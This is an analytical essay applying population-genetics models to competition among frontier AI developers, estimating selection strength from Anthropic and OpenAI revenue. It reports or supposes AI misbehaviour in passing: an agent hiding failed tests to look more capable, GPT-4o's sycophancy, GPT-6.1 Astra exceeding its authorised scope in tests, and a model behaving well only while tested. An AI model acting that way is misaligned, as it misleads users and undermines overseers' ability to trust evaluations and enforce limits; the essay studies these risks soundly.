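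Faster research also shortens only part of a generation. Suppose a new model takes twelve weeks, of which research and coding take six, training takes four and testing takes two. If AI systems made research and coding ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.6 weeks, a little over half. To cut it much further, developers would have to shorten training and testing too. AI systems might help with both, by finding training methods that need less compute or by running the tests, but more capable models also need longer tests.

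OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, most of the coming decade would fall after that date, and an estimate of the number of generations based on releases from 2024 to 2026 could be far too low. Developers have also slowed down because their models became more capable. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th, because it was concerned about what its newest models could do.

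## How strongly frontier models are selected

More generations help selection only if a trait gives its lineage some advantage in each generation. The fourth premise of the small-numbers argument is that this advantage is near or below one over the effective number of lineages, which is 0.2 for five lineages. Nobody has measured this advantage for deception, flattery or self-preservation. But we know enough about AI companies' revenue to estimate how fast one lineage gains on another, and we can then ask how much of that gain a single trait could explain.

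### Estimating s from two companies' sales

In the Wright–Fisher model, selection multiplies a variant's odds by 1 + s in each generation, so the quick starter's odds in the town of five bakeries rise from 1 to 4 to 1.1 to 4. To estimate s from data, we run the calculation backwards. If t generations pass between two measurements,

1 + s = (final odds / initial odds)^(1/t).

The odds between two rivals are the size of one divided by the size of the other, so we don't need the size of the whole market.

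Investors track AI companies by annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. Anthropic said its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2026), and Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's chief financial officer put its run rate at over $20 billion for 2025, and investors estimated it at about $40 billion in August 2026.

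Anthropic's odds relative to OpenAI rose about 3.6-fold, from 9/20 (0.45) to 65/40 (about 1.6). Seven months is about four generations if we count each new top model as one generation and use the pace of the company that released them fastest in 2026. The fourth root of 3.6 is 1.38, so the selection coefficient s is about 0.4 per generation, twice the threshold for five lineages.

If a generation is instead the time a market response takes to reach the next design, only about one generation passed, and s is about 2.6. Chance also has a larger effect over a longer generation, so the higher s doesn't mean that selection outweighed chance by a wider margin.

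The formula counts the whole change in odds as selection, including any part due to luck. Suppose luck typically changes a company's growth in each generation by half its expected value, the case that gave five equal lineages an Ne of 20. After four generations, the odds between two equally good companies would typically have changed nearly fourfold in one direction or the other. A single 3.6-fold change is therefore weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

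### How the accounting changes the estimate

The run rates come from company statements and leaks rather than audited accounts, and a single report can move the estimate of s across the threshold. At the end of September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's run rate was nearing $70 billion. That put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic again and undid nearly half of Anthropic's gain on a logarithmic scale. The estimate fell from 0.4 to about 0.16.

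Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that OpenAI's own method gave $50 billion. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales.

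The difference in method would cancel out if it always inflated Anthropic's figures by the same proportion relative to OpenAI's, because it would multiply the initial and final odds equally. The September estimate was wrong because it compared a restated figure for OpenAI with an earlier one that OpenAI had presumably calculated by its own method.

The table shows how s depends on the figures we choose. All four estimates start from odds of 0.45 at the end of 2025. For early October, Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* put Anthropic's run rate at about $65 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) took its figure from Anthropic's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

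| Run rates, Anthropic against OpenAI | Final odds | Change in odds | Generations | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65B against $40B, end of July | 1.6 | 3.6-fold | 4 | 0.38 |
| $65B against $70B, end of September | 0.9 | 2.1-fold | 5 | 0.16 |
| $65B against $50B, end of September | 1.3 | 2.9-fold | 5 | 0.24 |
| $81B against $50B, end of October | 1.6 | 3.6-fold | 6 | 0.24 |

The $40 billion in the first row has the same flaw as the $70 billion. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, citing the Financial Times, traces it to an earlier attempt to match Anthropic's method. We can roughly correct it using Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026), which reports OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that annualised revenue grew by 70% in the third quarter. If annualised revenue ended the quarter at $50 billion, it began at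 about $29 billion and, with steady growth, reached about $35 billion by the end of July. Using $35 billion would raise s in the first row to 0.42.

Run rates also exaggerate short bursts of sales. Anthropic reportedly multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. Willison (2026) quotes this formula from Reuters Breakingviews. Booked quarterly revenue is steadier. Anthropic's first-half total of $16.3 billion comes from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen* gives both companies' second-quarter figures and OpenAI's first-quarter figure. Anthropic's third-quarter figure comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*,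 and OpenAI's comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Odds | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7B | $5.7B | 0.82 | |
| April to June | $11.6B | $6.7B | 1.73 | 2.1-fold |
| July to September | $16.8B | $10.0B | 1.68 | 0.97-fold |

Anthropic's odds doubled between the first and second quarters and fell slightly in the third. If each quarter were a generation, s would be 1.1 from the first quarter to the second and −0.03 from the second to the third. The one-over-Ne rule assumes an advantage that stays roughly constant for many generations, which these figures don't show.

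### Product, lineage and trait

Even a reliable estimate of s from revenue would describe the companies' sales, which depend on more than their models. Outlook Business, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, attributes Anthropic's second-quarter momentum, as ChatGPT's growth slowed, to its programming tool Claude Code. The Straits Times credits OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to new models, price cuts and agents that automate work. Brockman singled out the model GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks.

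A popular product can make an ordinary model sell well. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had little presence in discussions of programming tools in the first half of the year, even though it already had Codex. A weak product can also belong to a strong lineage, because a lineage's prospects also depend on its developer's money, chips and staff. Google, for example, can pay for new Gemini models from its advertising income, regardless of how many people subscribe to Gemini.

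A single trait's advantage is usually even smaller, because the trait is only one of many influences on sales. These influences multiply, so we can compare them on a logarithmic scale. Over four generations and a 3.6-fold change in odds, a trait with s = 0.2 would account for 57% of Anthropic's gain. If Ne is 20 and the threshold is 0.05, a trait would need to account for 15% of the gain to reach the threshold.

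A model's programming skill or its price could plausibly have an effect that large. The fourth premise is therefore probably false for abilities that customers pay for directly. The evidence is thinner for the traits on Hendrycks's list. Deception, flattery and self-preservation appear in none of the explanations above, but journalists and executives would probably overlook a trait that customers did not notice.

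Some of these traits may also affect sales by changing how capable a model appears. A programming agent that hid failed tests would appear to finish more tasks, and it might sell better until customers discovered the faults. That could take a few minutes for some kinds of work and much longer than a quarter for others.

### Selection of and selection for

Suppose two developers sell equally capable models and start with the same revenue. One model flatters its users and costs half as much as the other. After four generations, the flattering model earns 3.6 times as much as the other, so the formula gives s = 0.4 for its lineage. If customers chose it entirely for its price, flattery contributed nothing to this advantage and spread by hitchhiking on the low price.

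The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", from his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, applies here. He describes a toy that contains balls of several sizes, each size a different colour, and layers with holes that get smaller toward the bottom. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the lowest layer. There is selection of green balls, but selection for small size, because size is what lets a ball through. The small balls would still reach the bottom if they were painted red.

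In the same way, the example involves selection of flattering models but selection for low price. The test is whether the cheap model would have done as well if it had flattered its users less. Revenue figures can't show this, because they only cover the model as it was.

Hitchhiking can spread a trait that harms its lineage. Suppose a lineage's low prices multiply its odds by 1.4 in each generation, while its flattery annoys enough customers to multiply them by 0.95. The combined factor is 1.33, so flattery spreads along with the low prices even though each generation would have done better without it.

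Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents, so a hitchhiking variant eventually separates from the useful one that carried it. A model with a single predecessor gets no such mixing, but its developer can deliberately train a trait out. A hitchhiking trait therefore lasts only while the developer fails to notice it, doesn't mind it or can't remove it.

Biologists use multiple regression to separate the effects of traits that occur together, following a method that Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published in 1983. They measure several traits and the number of offspring in many individuals, then estimate how much each trait affects that number when the others stay the same. With one data point from each of five lineages, a regression with only four traits fits the data perfectly whatever the true causes are. Adding later generations helps less than it might, because each lineage keeps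 most of its traits and so largely repeats the same comparison.

Developers can measure selection better by experiment. A company could randomly assign customers to two versions of a model that differ mainly in how much they flatter, then compare how many customers stay with each. This would measure selection for flattery among that company's users, but not how much those customers affect the company's ability to build its next model.

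### Traits that promote themselves

A trait can also spread without making a model better or cheaper. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software controls how its output is divided between the two, and the new machines run the same software. A small software error can make a machine produce more copies of itself and fewer of the goods people want.

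If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for such machines. Firms then use them less, and the machines disappear. Ely and Szentes think perfect transparency is unrealistic, so they also consider buyers who see only a noisy signal of how each machine performs. A small error is then hard to distinguish from normal variation. As the error gets smaller, its reproductive advantage shrinks, but the market penalty shrinks much faster, so a small enough error always gives a net advantage.

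Small errors can then accumulate. Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This holds for any imperfect signal, however accurate.

Their model separates a trait's advantage from the product's value, since self-promoting machines spread while serving people worse. But their stability test leaves out drift, so even an advantage of one in a thousand is enough to upset the efficient outcome. Among five lineages, chance would outweigh an advantage that small. A larger error would have a larger advantage, but buyers would detect it more easily. In a small population, a self-promoting trait has to be strong enough to outweigh chance and weak enough to escape notice, which may be impossible.

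The comparison with current AI is also loose. Ely and Szentes mention developers' use of models to help train other models as a present-day example of AI reproducing AI. But people still decide how much computing power goes to the next model, and a model has few ways to increase its successor's share.

### Does a company with fewer customers leave fewer successors?

Revenue is only a proxy for fitness, because s is zero if every company replaces its own model with one successor, however much their sales differ. Company accounts show that the connection between a model's sales and its number of successors has been weak so far.

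Anthropic had an operating loss of $551 million on revenue of $41 million in 2023, according to Financial Express. In 2024 it lost $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million. If lineages had depended on customer revenue alone, Anthropic's would have ended before it could overtake OpenAI. *Anthropic's IPO*, in Daily Sabah, reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion.

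OpenAI now depends on investors in the same way. It lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). By then it had fallen behind Anthropic in revenue, yet it released GPT-6.1 Terra in October and then GPT-6.2 Astra.

Investors respond to sales because they are paying for future revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion alongside that revenue. Of this loss, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge that arose because the company's valuation had increased. Its operating loss was only $693 million. Fast growth had made it easier for Anthropic to raise money, even though it also produced a large loss on paper.

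If doubling a company's revenue relative to a rival's raised its relative spending on the next model by 10%, a 3.6-fold change in revenue odds would change the odds in spending by a factor of only 1.19. Over four generations, s would be about 0.045, which is far below 0.2 and slightly below 0.05, the threshold when Ne is 20. If doubling relative revenue also doubled relative spending, s would remain 0.4. Nobody outside the companies knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between a start-up that relies on investors and a company such as Google.

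The connection could become stronger. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing, and expects about half of that cost by the end of 2030. Daily Sabah reports that the company can't cancel many of its agreements. These contracts secure computing power for later models, so a year of weak revenue might not reduce it. But a long fall in revenue would leave the company with bills it could not pay. Selection would then be weak in most years and severe in the few when companies without enough money failed or merged. In such a year, the traits of a failed company's models would disappear together, whether or not those traits had anything to do with its debts.

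### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In a few public cases, a model's behaviour affected how long it survived, prolonging its use in some and shortening it in others. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they missed the older model's warm and encouraging manner and some because they had built their work around it. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days and soon made GPT-5 warmer. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own account, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

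The campaign kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, and it probably changed the model's successor, which matters more for evolution. A small group of committed users can evidently preserve a trait, since OpenAI responded to how strongly people felt as well as how many there were. Warmth and flattery are different traits, although GPT-4o had shown both. In April 2025, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to the model within days because it flattered users too much.

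Both GPT-4o and GPT-5 were OpenAI models, so the episode did not directly move successors from one lineage to another. It could have affected competition between companies if disappointed subscribers had left for a rival. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, which suggests that it took this risk seriously but doesn't show how many would have left.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests. This runs against what Hendrycks expects, which is that competition will favour weak moral constraints, a trait close to weak respect for limits. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI also paused work on some other new models while it expanded its monitoring.

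OpenAI's staff made this choice before any customer could use the model. The decision therefore shows selection inside a company, but it is little evidence of whether the market would have selected against the trait. It also depended on the tests, so a model that stayed within its limits during testing and exceeded them later would have passed.

OpenAI's caution may have cost it sales. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). EconoTimes gives no source for these figures and does not connect them with the shelved model. Price cuts or competition could equally explain the slower growth, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale for part of that period.

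A single event can disprove a general claim. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that commercial pressure doesn't always make a developer release its newest flagship, and the GPT-4o campaign shows that users care about more than a model's capability. We also know something about why the company acted in both cases, which is better evidence of cause than a change in market share.

A single event can't show how strong selection is. Suppose a model with a certain trait has a 50% chance of staying on sale if the trait does nothing, and a 55% chance if the trait helps, which corresponds to s = 0.1. If one such model stays on sale, the odds that the trait helps rather than does nothing rise by a factor of only 1.1. Telling the two apart takes many such events, and the statistical tests for doing so need longer records than AI has.

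The public cases are also a biased sample. Campaigns by angry users and cancelled flagship models make the news, but slow changes in a model's customer base may go unreported, whether customers leave because they are tired of its flattery or join because it never tells them they are wrong.

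## How far a trait can move in twelve generations, and whether it would show

There are too few public cases to estimate how strongly the market selects on deception or flattery. We can still calculate how far an advantage of a given size would move a trait in a dozen generations, and whether an observer could tell the result from luck.

### Twelve generations without luck

If we ignore chance, a trait's odds multiply by 1 + s in every generation. At s = 0.1, a trait that starts in 20% of lineages reaches 44% after twelve generations. At s = 0.2 it reaches 69%, and at s = 0.5 it reaches 97%.

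For a trait to go from 20% to 80%, its odds must rise 16-fold, which takes 29 generations at s = 0.1 but only seven at s = 0.5. Rarer traits take longer to reach 80%. One that starts at 1% reaches 3% in twelve generations at s = 0.1 and 57% at s = 0.5.

Based on revenue figures up to July 2026, Anthropic had an advantage (s) of about 0.4 per generation over OpenAI. If that advantage lasted, a trait responsible for all of it would go from a 20% share to 93% in twelve generations. A trait responsible for a tenth of it, on a logarithmic scale, would have an s of about 0.034, and its share would rise only to 27%. So a weak trait's share would change little in a decade, even if luck played no part.

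### The same generations with luck

The 44% forecast is for a very large population. Among five lineages, the share with the trait almost never ends up near 44%. In the Wright–Fisher model, a trait that starts in one of five lineages with s = 0.1 has disappeared after twelve generations in 69% of cases and has spread to all five in 25%. In the remaining 6%, some lineages have it and others don't. The average share across all cases is 28%.

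The average is so far below 44% because more than half of the traits disappear by the fourth generation, and a trait that has disappeared can no longer benefit from its advantage.

| Advantage s | Share after 12 generations without luck | Chance of eventually taking over all five lineages | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 37% | 63% |
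| 0.5 | 97% | 57% | 43% |

Drift leaves five lineages with only about 7% of their initial diversity after twelve generations. So if every frontier model flattered its users in the late 2030s, that alone would not show that flattery had helped anyone compete. With an effective population size of 20, 54% of the diversity would remain, so uniformity would be more surprising, though copying between developers could still explain it.

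### The advantage needed to show above chance

Over t generations, selection moves a trait's share by about s·p(1 − p)·t, provided the share doesn't go far from p. Over the same period drift scatters the share with a standard deviation of √(t·p(1 − p)/Ne). Statisticians usually take notice when a result lies about two standard deviations from what chance would give on average, because chance goes that far only about one time in twenty. Setting the effect of selection equal to twice the scatter gives

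s ≈ 2/√(t·Ne·p(1 − p)).

For twelve generations, an Ne of 5 and an even split, the required s is 0.52. A lineage with the trait would have to leave about one and a half successors for every one a rival leaves, in every generation. Even then, the trait would fall short of the threshold half the time, since chance is as likely to hold it back as to help it. For an 80% chance of passing, s would have to be about 0.72.

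These figures are too optimistic. The formula assumes that the share stays near one half, but here it gives a scatter of 77 percentage points, and a share that starts at 50% can't move more than 50 points either way. With five lineages, one version of the trait has usually taken over well before the twelfth generation, and generations after that add no evidence.

We can correct for this roughly. The evidence from each generation is proportional to p(1 − p), which drift multiplies by an average of 1 − 1/Ne per generation. With an Ne of 5, twelve generations then provide as much evidence as 4.7 generations at the original level of variety. Using 4.7 instead of 12 raises the required s to 0.83.

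| Ne | Advantage at which selection outweighs chance (1/Ne) | Advantage needed to show after 12 generations, simple formula | The same, corrected for lost variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.0002 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The correction still leaves out the variety that selection itself uses up, so the true requirement is somewhat higher when s is large.

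Waiting longer helps little, because a single population never provides more evidence than about Ne generations at its original level of variation would. For a trait that starts in half the population, the s needed to detect selection therefore never falls below 4/Ne, which is four times the threshold at which selection outweighs chance. An advantage between those two values influences which lineage wins, but one history is not enough to reveal it. This limit does not apply if developers reintroduce a trait after it disappears, because each reintroduction is a new trial.

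Whether a trait eventually takes over is also weak evidence of selection. A neutral trait that starts in one of five lineages takes over 20% of the time, and a trait with s = 0.5 does so 57% of the time. Seeing a trait take over therefore raises the odds that it had s = 0.5, rather than no advantage, by a factor of only 2.9. For s = 0.1 the factor is 1.4. The factor could not exceed five even if the trait were certain to take over.

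Biologists face the same limit. *Longitudinal linked-read sequencing reveals ecological and evolutionary responses*, a study of gut bacteria during a course of antibiotics, estimates s from the change in a variant's log-odds, as the last section did for the two companies' revenue. According to the study, this estimate can ignore drift only if Ne·s·f(1 − f) is much greater than one, where f is the variant's share. For two companies of similar size and s = 0.4, the product is 2 if Ne is 20 and 0.5 if Ne is 5, so drift can't be ignored in either case.

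*Multi-locus Analysis of Genomic Time Series Data from Experimental Evolution* is about populations of the size researchers keep when breeding mice or fruit flies. Drift is strong in populations this small, so the paper covers only selection coefficients larger than those in earlier work on yeast and bacteria. These populations are still far larger than the population of frontier AI lineages.

### Tests for selection in a time series

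Population geneticists have built tests for whether drift alone could explain changes in a variant's share recorded at several dates. The best known is the frequency increment test, which Alison Feder, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and Joshua Plotkin introduced in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013).

The test takes the change between each measurement and the next and divides it by an amount proportional to √(v(1 − v)·Δt), where v is the share before the change and Δt is the time between the two measurements. This puts the changes on a common scale, because drift moves a share further when the population is evenly split and when more time passes. *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* explains that the rescaled changes are approximately normally distributed with a mean of zero under drift, while selection shifts the mean away from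 zero. An ordinary t-test then compares the average rescaled change with zero. The test doesn't require knowing Ne in advance, because the scatter among the changes reflects the strength of drift.

We can try the test on the quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue was 45.2%, 63.4% and 62.7% in the first three quarters of 2026. The two changes, a large rise and a slight fall, give a t-statistic of 0.9. With only two changes, the statistic would have to exceed 12.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 0.9 in either direction about half the time.

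Weekly sales figures for the same nine months would lower the threshold from 12.7 to about 2, but they would barely strengthen the signal. Frequent measurements give a good estimate of how much a share fluctuates, but they do little to improve the estimate of a steady trend, which depends mainly on the length of the record. *Quantifying evolutionary dynamics from variant-frequency time series* (Khatri 2016) shows with simulated data that researchers can accurately recover the strength of both drift and selection if selection is strong and they sample often enough. Companies and analysts could supply the frequent samples, but accurate estimates would still require strong selection.

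The test can also fail when selection is very strong. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) notes that the test's power rises with the number of time points but is low at both extremes of selection strength. A very weak advantage looks like drift, while a very strong one carries the variant to fixation so quickly that the rest of the series contains no information. Having only five lineages leaves a narrow range between these extremes, because an advantage large enough to distinguish from drift would also carry the variant to fixation within a few generations.

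Selection can be hard to detect even with good data. In one experiment, biologists kept 592 populations of baker's yeast for 1,000 generations and sequenced several of them. Feder and her colleagues applied two tests to each of three mutations that were probably beneficial, because they had appeared and spread independently in several populations. According to *Self-contained Beta-with-Spikes approximation for inference under a Wright–Fisher model*, only one of the six analyses detected selection. The repetition across separate populations was more convincing evidence of selection, but the AI industry has only one population to study.

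Language is a closer comparison for AI models than yeast is, because people pass it on by learning. Mitchell Newberry and colleagues' 2017 paper *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* applied the test to centuries of English text. It covered past-tense verbs with two competing forms, such as "lighted" and "lit", the spread of "do" in questions and negative sentences, and changes in how English expresses negation. The paper could rule out drift in some cases, but not for most of the verbs, and it found that drift was stronger for rare words.

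*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* repeated the analysis. It confirmed that drift plays a larger part in language change than linguists had assumed, but also found that the result for a single word could change with the length of the periods into which the researchers divided the texts. Anyone testing AI lineages would face a similar choice, with worse consequences. Counting whole-number versions gives a company a handful of data points in a decade, while counting top models gives it dozens, and an analyst could pick whichever count produced the more interesting result.

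The advantage may also change over time. *Detecting and Quantifying Changing Selection Intensities from Time-Sampled Polymorphism Data* (Shim, Laurent and colleagues, 2016) recalls a dispute between Fisher and Wright about the changing frequency of a variant in a moth population, in which Wright suggested that selection had fluctuated. Flattery could easily have such a history. Suppose it multiplies a lineage's odds by 1.5 in each of six generations. Then a scandal turns customers against it, and it divides them by 1.5 in each of the next six. The odds end where they began, although selection was strong throughout. Shim and colleagues estimate when such a reversal happened and how strong selection was on each side of it, but this splits an already short record in two. With six generations and an Ne of 5, even the optimistic formula requires an s of 0.73 on each side.

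### A hundred traits in five lineages

*Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies* (Nishino, 2013) points out that the frequency increment test is unbiased only if the population size is constant and the measurements contain no sampling noise. Frontier AI meets neither condition. The number of developers within ten points of the best model went from two to eight in one year, and a model's deception score depends on which questions the testers happened to ask.

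Nishino handles a changing population by tracking many other variants at the same time. If they are independent of the variant being tested, their movements show how much the population has been drifting. With enough of these reference variants, his test also detects selection more often than the original test does.

Measuring more traits would not give the same benefit for AI, because each lineage passes its traits on together. If a laboratory scored every frontier model on a hundred traits, from politeness to willingness to break rules, the hundred scores would not be independent.

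In a sexual population, reshuffling of the parents' genes breaks up these associations. *Quantifying Selection with Pool-Seq Time Series Data* describes how neutral variants close to a favoured one on the chromosome hitchhike along as it spreads. Variety drops in that stretch of DNA but not in more distant stretches, and biologists use the contrast to find where selection acted. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series Using Various Parametric Approximations* analyses genetic time series from two lines of chickens that breeders selected in opposite directions for the pH of their meat. The lines had effective sizes of 157 and 123. Of 40,199 positions in the genome, 39 showed selection, in 12 regions.

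An AI lineage offers no such contrast, because all its traits spread together when it succeeds. A yes-or-no trait that differs among five lineages can split them into two groups in only 15 ways. Among a hundred such traits, at least seven must therefore split the lineages in the same way, and those seven will change in frequency together as long as no lineage gains or loses any of them. Five lineages allow only four independent comparisons, however many traits a laboratory scores.

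Scoring many traits makes mistakes more likely. If one lineage takes over by luck, every trait that only it had will appear to have swept the frontier, and an analyst looking for dangerous traits may find several among them. Copying and deliberate changes by developers separate traits to some extent, as reshuffling does in animals. But they also change how common a trait is, so the resulting movements are not drift and can't serve as a reference for it.

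### Language models bred in the laboratory

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by breeding models themselves. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva bred populations of very small language models according to Wright–Fisher rules. The inherited trait was a number between 0 and 1 that set how much of a model's training text was program code with its brackets intact, rather than code with its brackets removed.

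Dalla Riva instead based fitness on whether each model assigned higher probability to correct code than to the same code with its brackets scrambled. The models received no labels identifying the correct code. Models trained without brackets did not distinguish the two, scoring −0.002 on this measure. A recipe value of 0.1 was enough to raise the score to 0.46, and the maximum value of 1 raised it to 0.78.

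Over 25 generations the average recipe value rose from 0.47 to 0.89, with some noise. In nearly every generation, the models chosen as parents had an average value at least as high as the population's. In a related experiment, where the training text did include labels for balanced and unbalanced brackets, the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

If we treat the recipe value as the share of a population with a yes-or-no trait, these rises correspond to an s of about 0.1 per generation, the same as the quick starter's. The comparison is rough because the recipe value has more than two possible levels and mutates. At that pace, the average in the first experiment would have been about 0.72 after twelve generations, a little over halfway to its final level. The population needed about two AI decades, at a dozen generations each, to reach that final level.

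The paper does not say how many models the population contained, a figure the small-numbers argument needs. It does check the role of chance in a Wright–Fisher experiment with the same kind of model. For each generation, Dalla Riva calculated how much selection should have lowered the models' average error given their fitness, and how far the random choice of parents should have scattered the result. The observed changes fell within two standard deviations of the expected ones 96% of the time, almost exactly as often as they should have. Selection was weak in any one generation, but its effects added up to a clear downward trend in average error.

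He could make this comparison because he had written the rule that decided which models reproduced. Nobody knows the rule for the AI industry, so nobody can calculate how much change or scatter to expect from it. A breeder can also repeat the experiment, or remove one factor, such as selection or inheritance, to see its effect. *Genomebook*, which simulated populations of language-model agents with inherited traits over eight generations, made 20 independent runs across three conditions and included a version without genes. The inherited traits moved as the selection rules implied, while the version without genes converged on the population averages.

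Repeating a run can also show how unpredictable a single run is. *value dynamics*, a project posted on the forum LessWrong, gave two open models (4 and 7 billion parameters) a trait such as a preference for risky gambles. In each round, a model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The individuals being selected are answers, so the selection happens within one lineage.

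The outcome was largely predictable from the first round. Measurements from that round alone, of how much the answers varied and how closely the judge's preferences tracked the trait, predicted the final level with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change. Most of the movement came in the first rounds and then levelled off. But in one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the trait rose in some and fell in others. The project traces this to the judge, whose agreement with the trait shifted as training changed the answers it was judging. An observer who saw only one of those runs would have drawn a confident conclusion about the direction of change, which might have been wrong.

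The most direct test of the small-numbers argument would be to breed a population of five models in which one trait has a known advantage, and to repeat the process many times. Nobody appears to have done this. The Wright–Fisher calculation predicts that with s = 0.1, a trait that starts in one of the five models should take over in about 28 of 100 runs, compared with 20 if it has no advantage. Even a hundred runs would only just distinguish the two, since chance typically shifts the count by four. The experiment would check the arithmetic under controlled conditions, but it would not show how strongly customers reward flattery.

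### How long selection among human groups takes

Competition between human groups is a precedent with real data, because these groups, like the competitors at the AI frontier, are organisations that carry customs from one generation to the next. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) examines how quickly such competition could spread a custom that helps a group. It uses ethnographic records from New Guinea to count how often groups broke up, usually after defeat in war, with the survivors joining other groups. Between about 2% and 31% of groups broke up in each generation, depending on the region.

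They concluded from these rates that one beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years, or 20 to 40 human generations of 25 years, to spread through a population of groups. That is several times too slow to explain customs that changed within a lifetime or two, but fast enough to matter over the course of history.

Turnover among the leading AI developers has been similar to turnover among the New Guinea groups. Newcomers took about one of eight places a year between 2024 and 2026, which is 6% to 12% per generation if a generation lasts six months to a year. If 20 to 40 generations is also the right scale for AI companies, a useful trait would take 10 to 40 years to spread through companies replacing one another. The comparison is loose because New Guinea had hundreds of groups, so luck could average out, and because AI companies that fall behind more often shrink than dissolve.

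Customs can spread much faster when groups imitate each other than when they replace each other. Boyd and Richerson showed this in a 2002 model, in which people copied their more successful neighbours and a beneficial norm passed from group to group without any group having to fail. AI developers watch their rivals closely and copy what seems to work, so a trait that spreads across the frontier within a decade has probably spread by imitation. Its speed depends on what developers notice about a rival's model and decide to reproduce.

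## Change by design and selection by breeders

Developers choose which traits to reproduce when they imitate a rival's model, and they redesign their own models at every step. The fifth premise of the small-numbers argument is that no selection elsewhere, such as among candidate models inside a laboratory, is stronger than competition between lineages. To test this premise, we have to separate the change that happens because some lineages grow faster than others from the change that developers make within each lineage, which we can do with the Price equation.

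### Sorting and redesign in three lineages

Suppose three lineages have equal numbers of users, and testers score each lineage's models from 0 to 100 on how much they flatter people.

| Lineage | Flattery now | Growth in users | Share of users afterwards | Flattery of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | × 0.8 | 26.7% | 35 |
| B | 40 | × 1.0 | 33.3% | 50 |
| C | 60 | × 1.2 | 40.0% | 55 |

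The flattery score of the average user's model rose from 40 to 48. If every new model had been as flattering as its parent, the average would still have risen to 42.7 because C gained users and A lost them. Sorting therefore contributed 2.7 points, and redesign contributed the other 5.3. The developers raised A's score by 15 and B's by 10, and cut C's by 5.

The same steps work for any number of lineages. Let z be a lineage's trait, d the change in that trait from its current model to the next, and w its growth divided by the average growth. The new average of the trait is the average of w(z + d), taken over the old shares. Subtract the old average of z, and the change is the average of (w − 1)z plus the average of wd. Because w averages one, the average of (w − 1)z is the covariance between growth and the trait, so

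change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + average of wd.

C left 1.5 successors for every one that A left, a selection coefficient of 0.5. This is well above the threshold of 0.2 for five lineages, but sorting still produced only a third of the change. If all three lineages had grown equally, redesign alone would have raised the average by 6.7 points.

The effect of sorting also depends on how much the scores differ. If the three scores had been 39, 40 and 41, the same growth rates would have moved the average by 0.13 points. Copying between developers makes their models more alike, so it weakens later sorting on the copied traits.

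### Which way successors change

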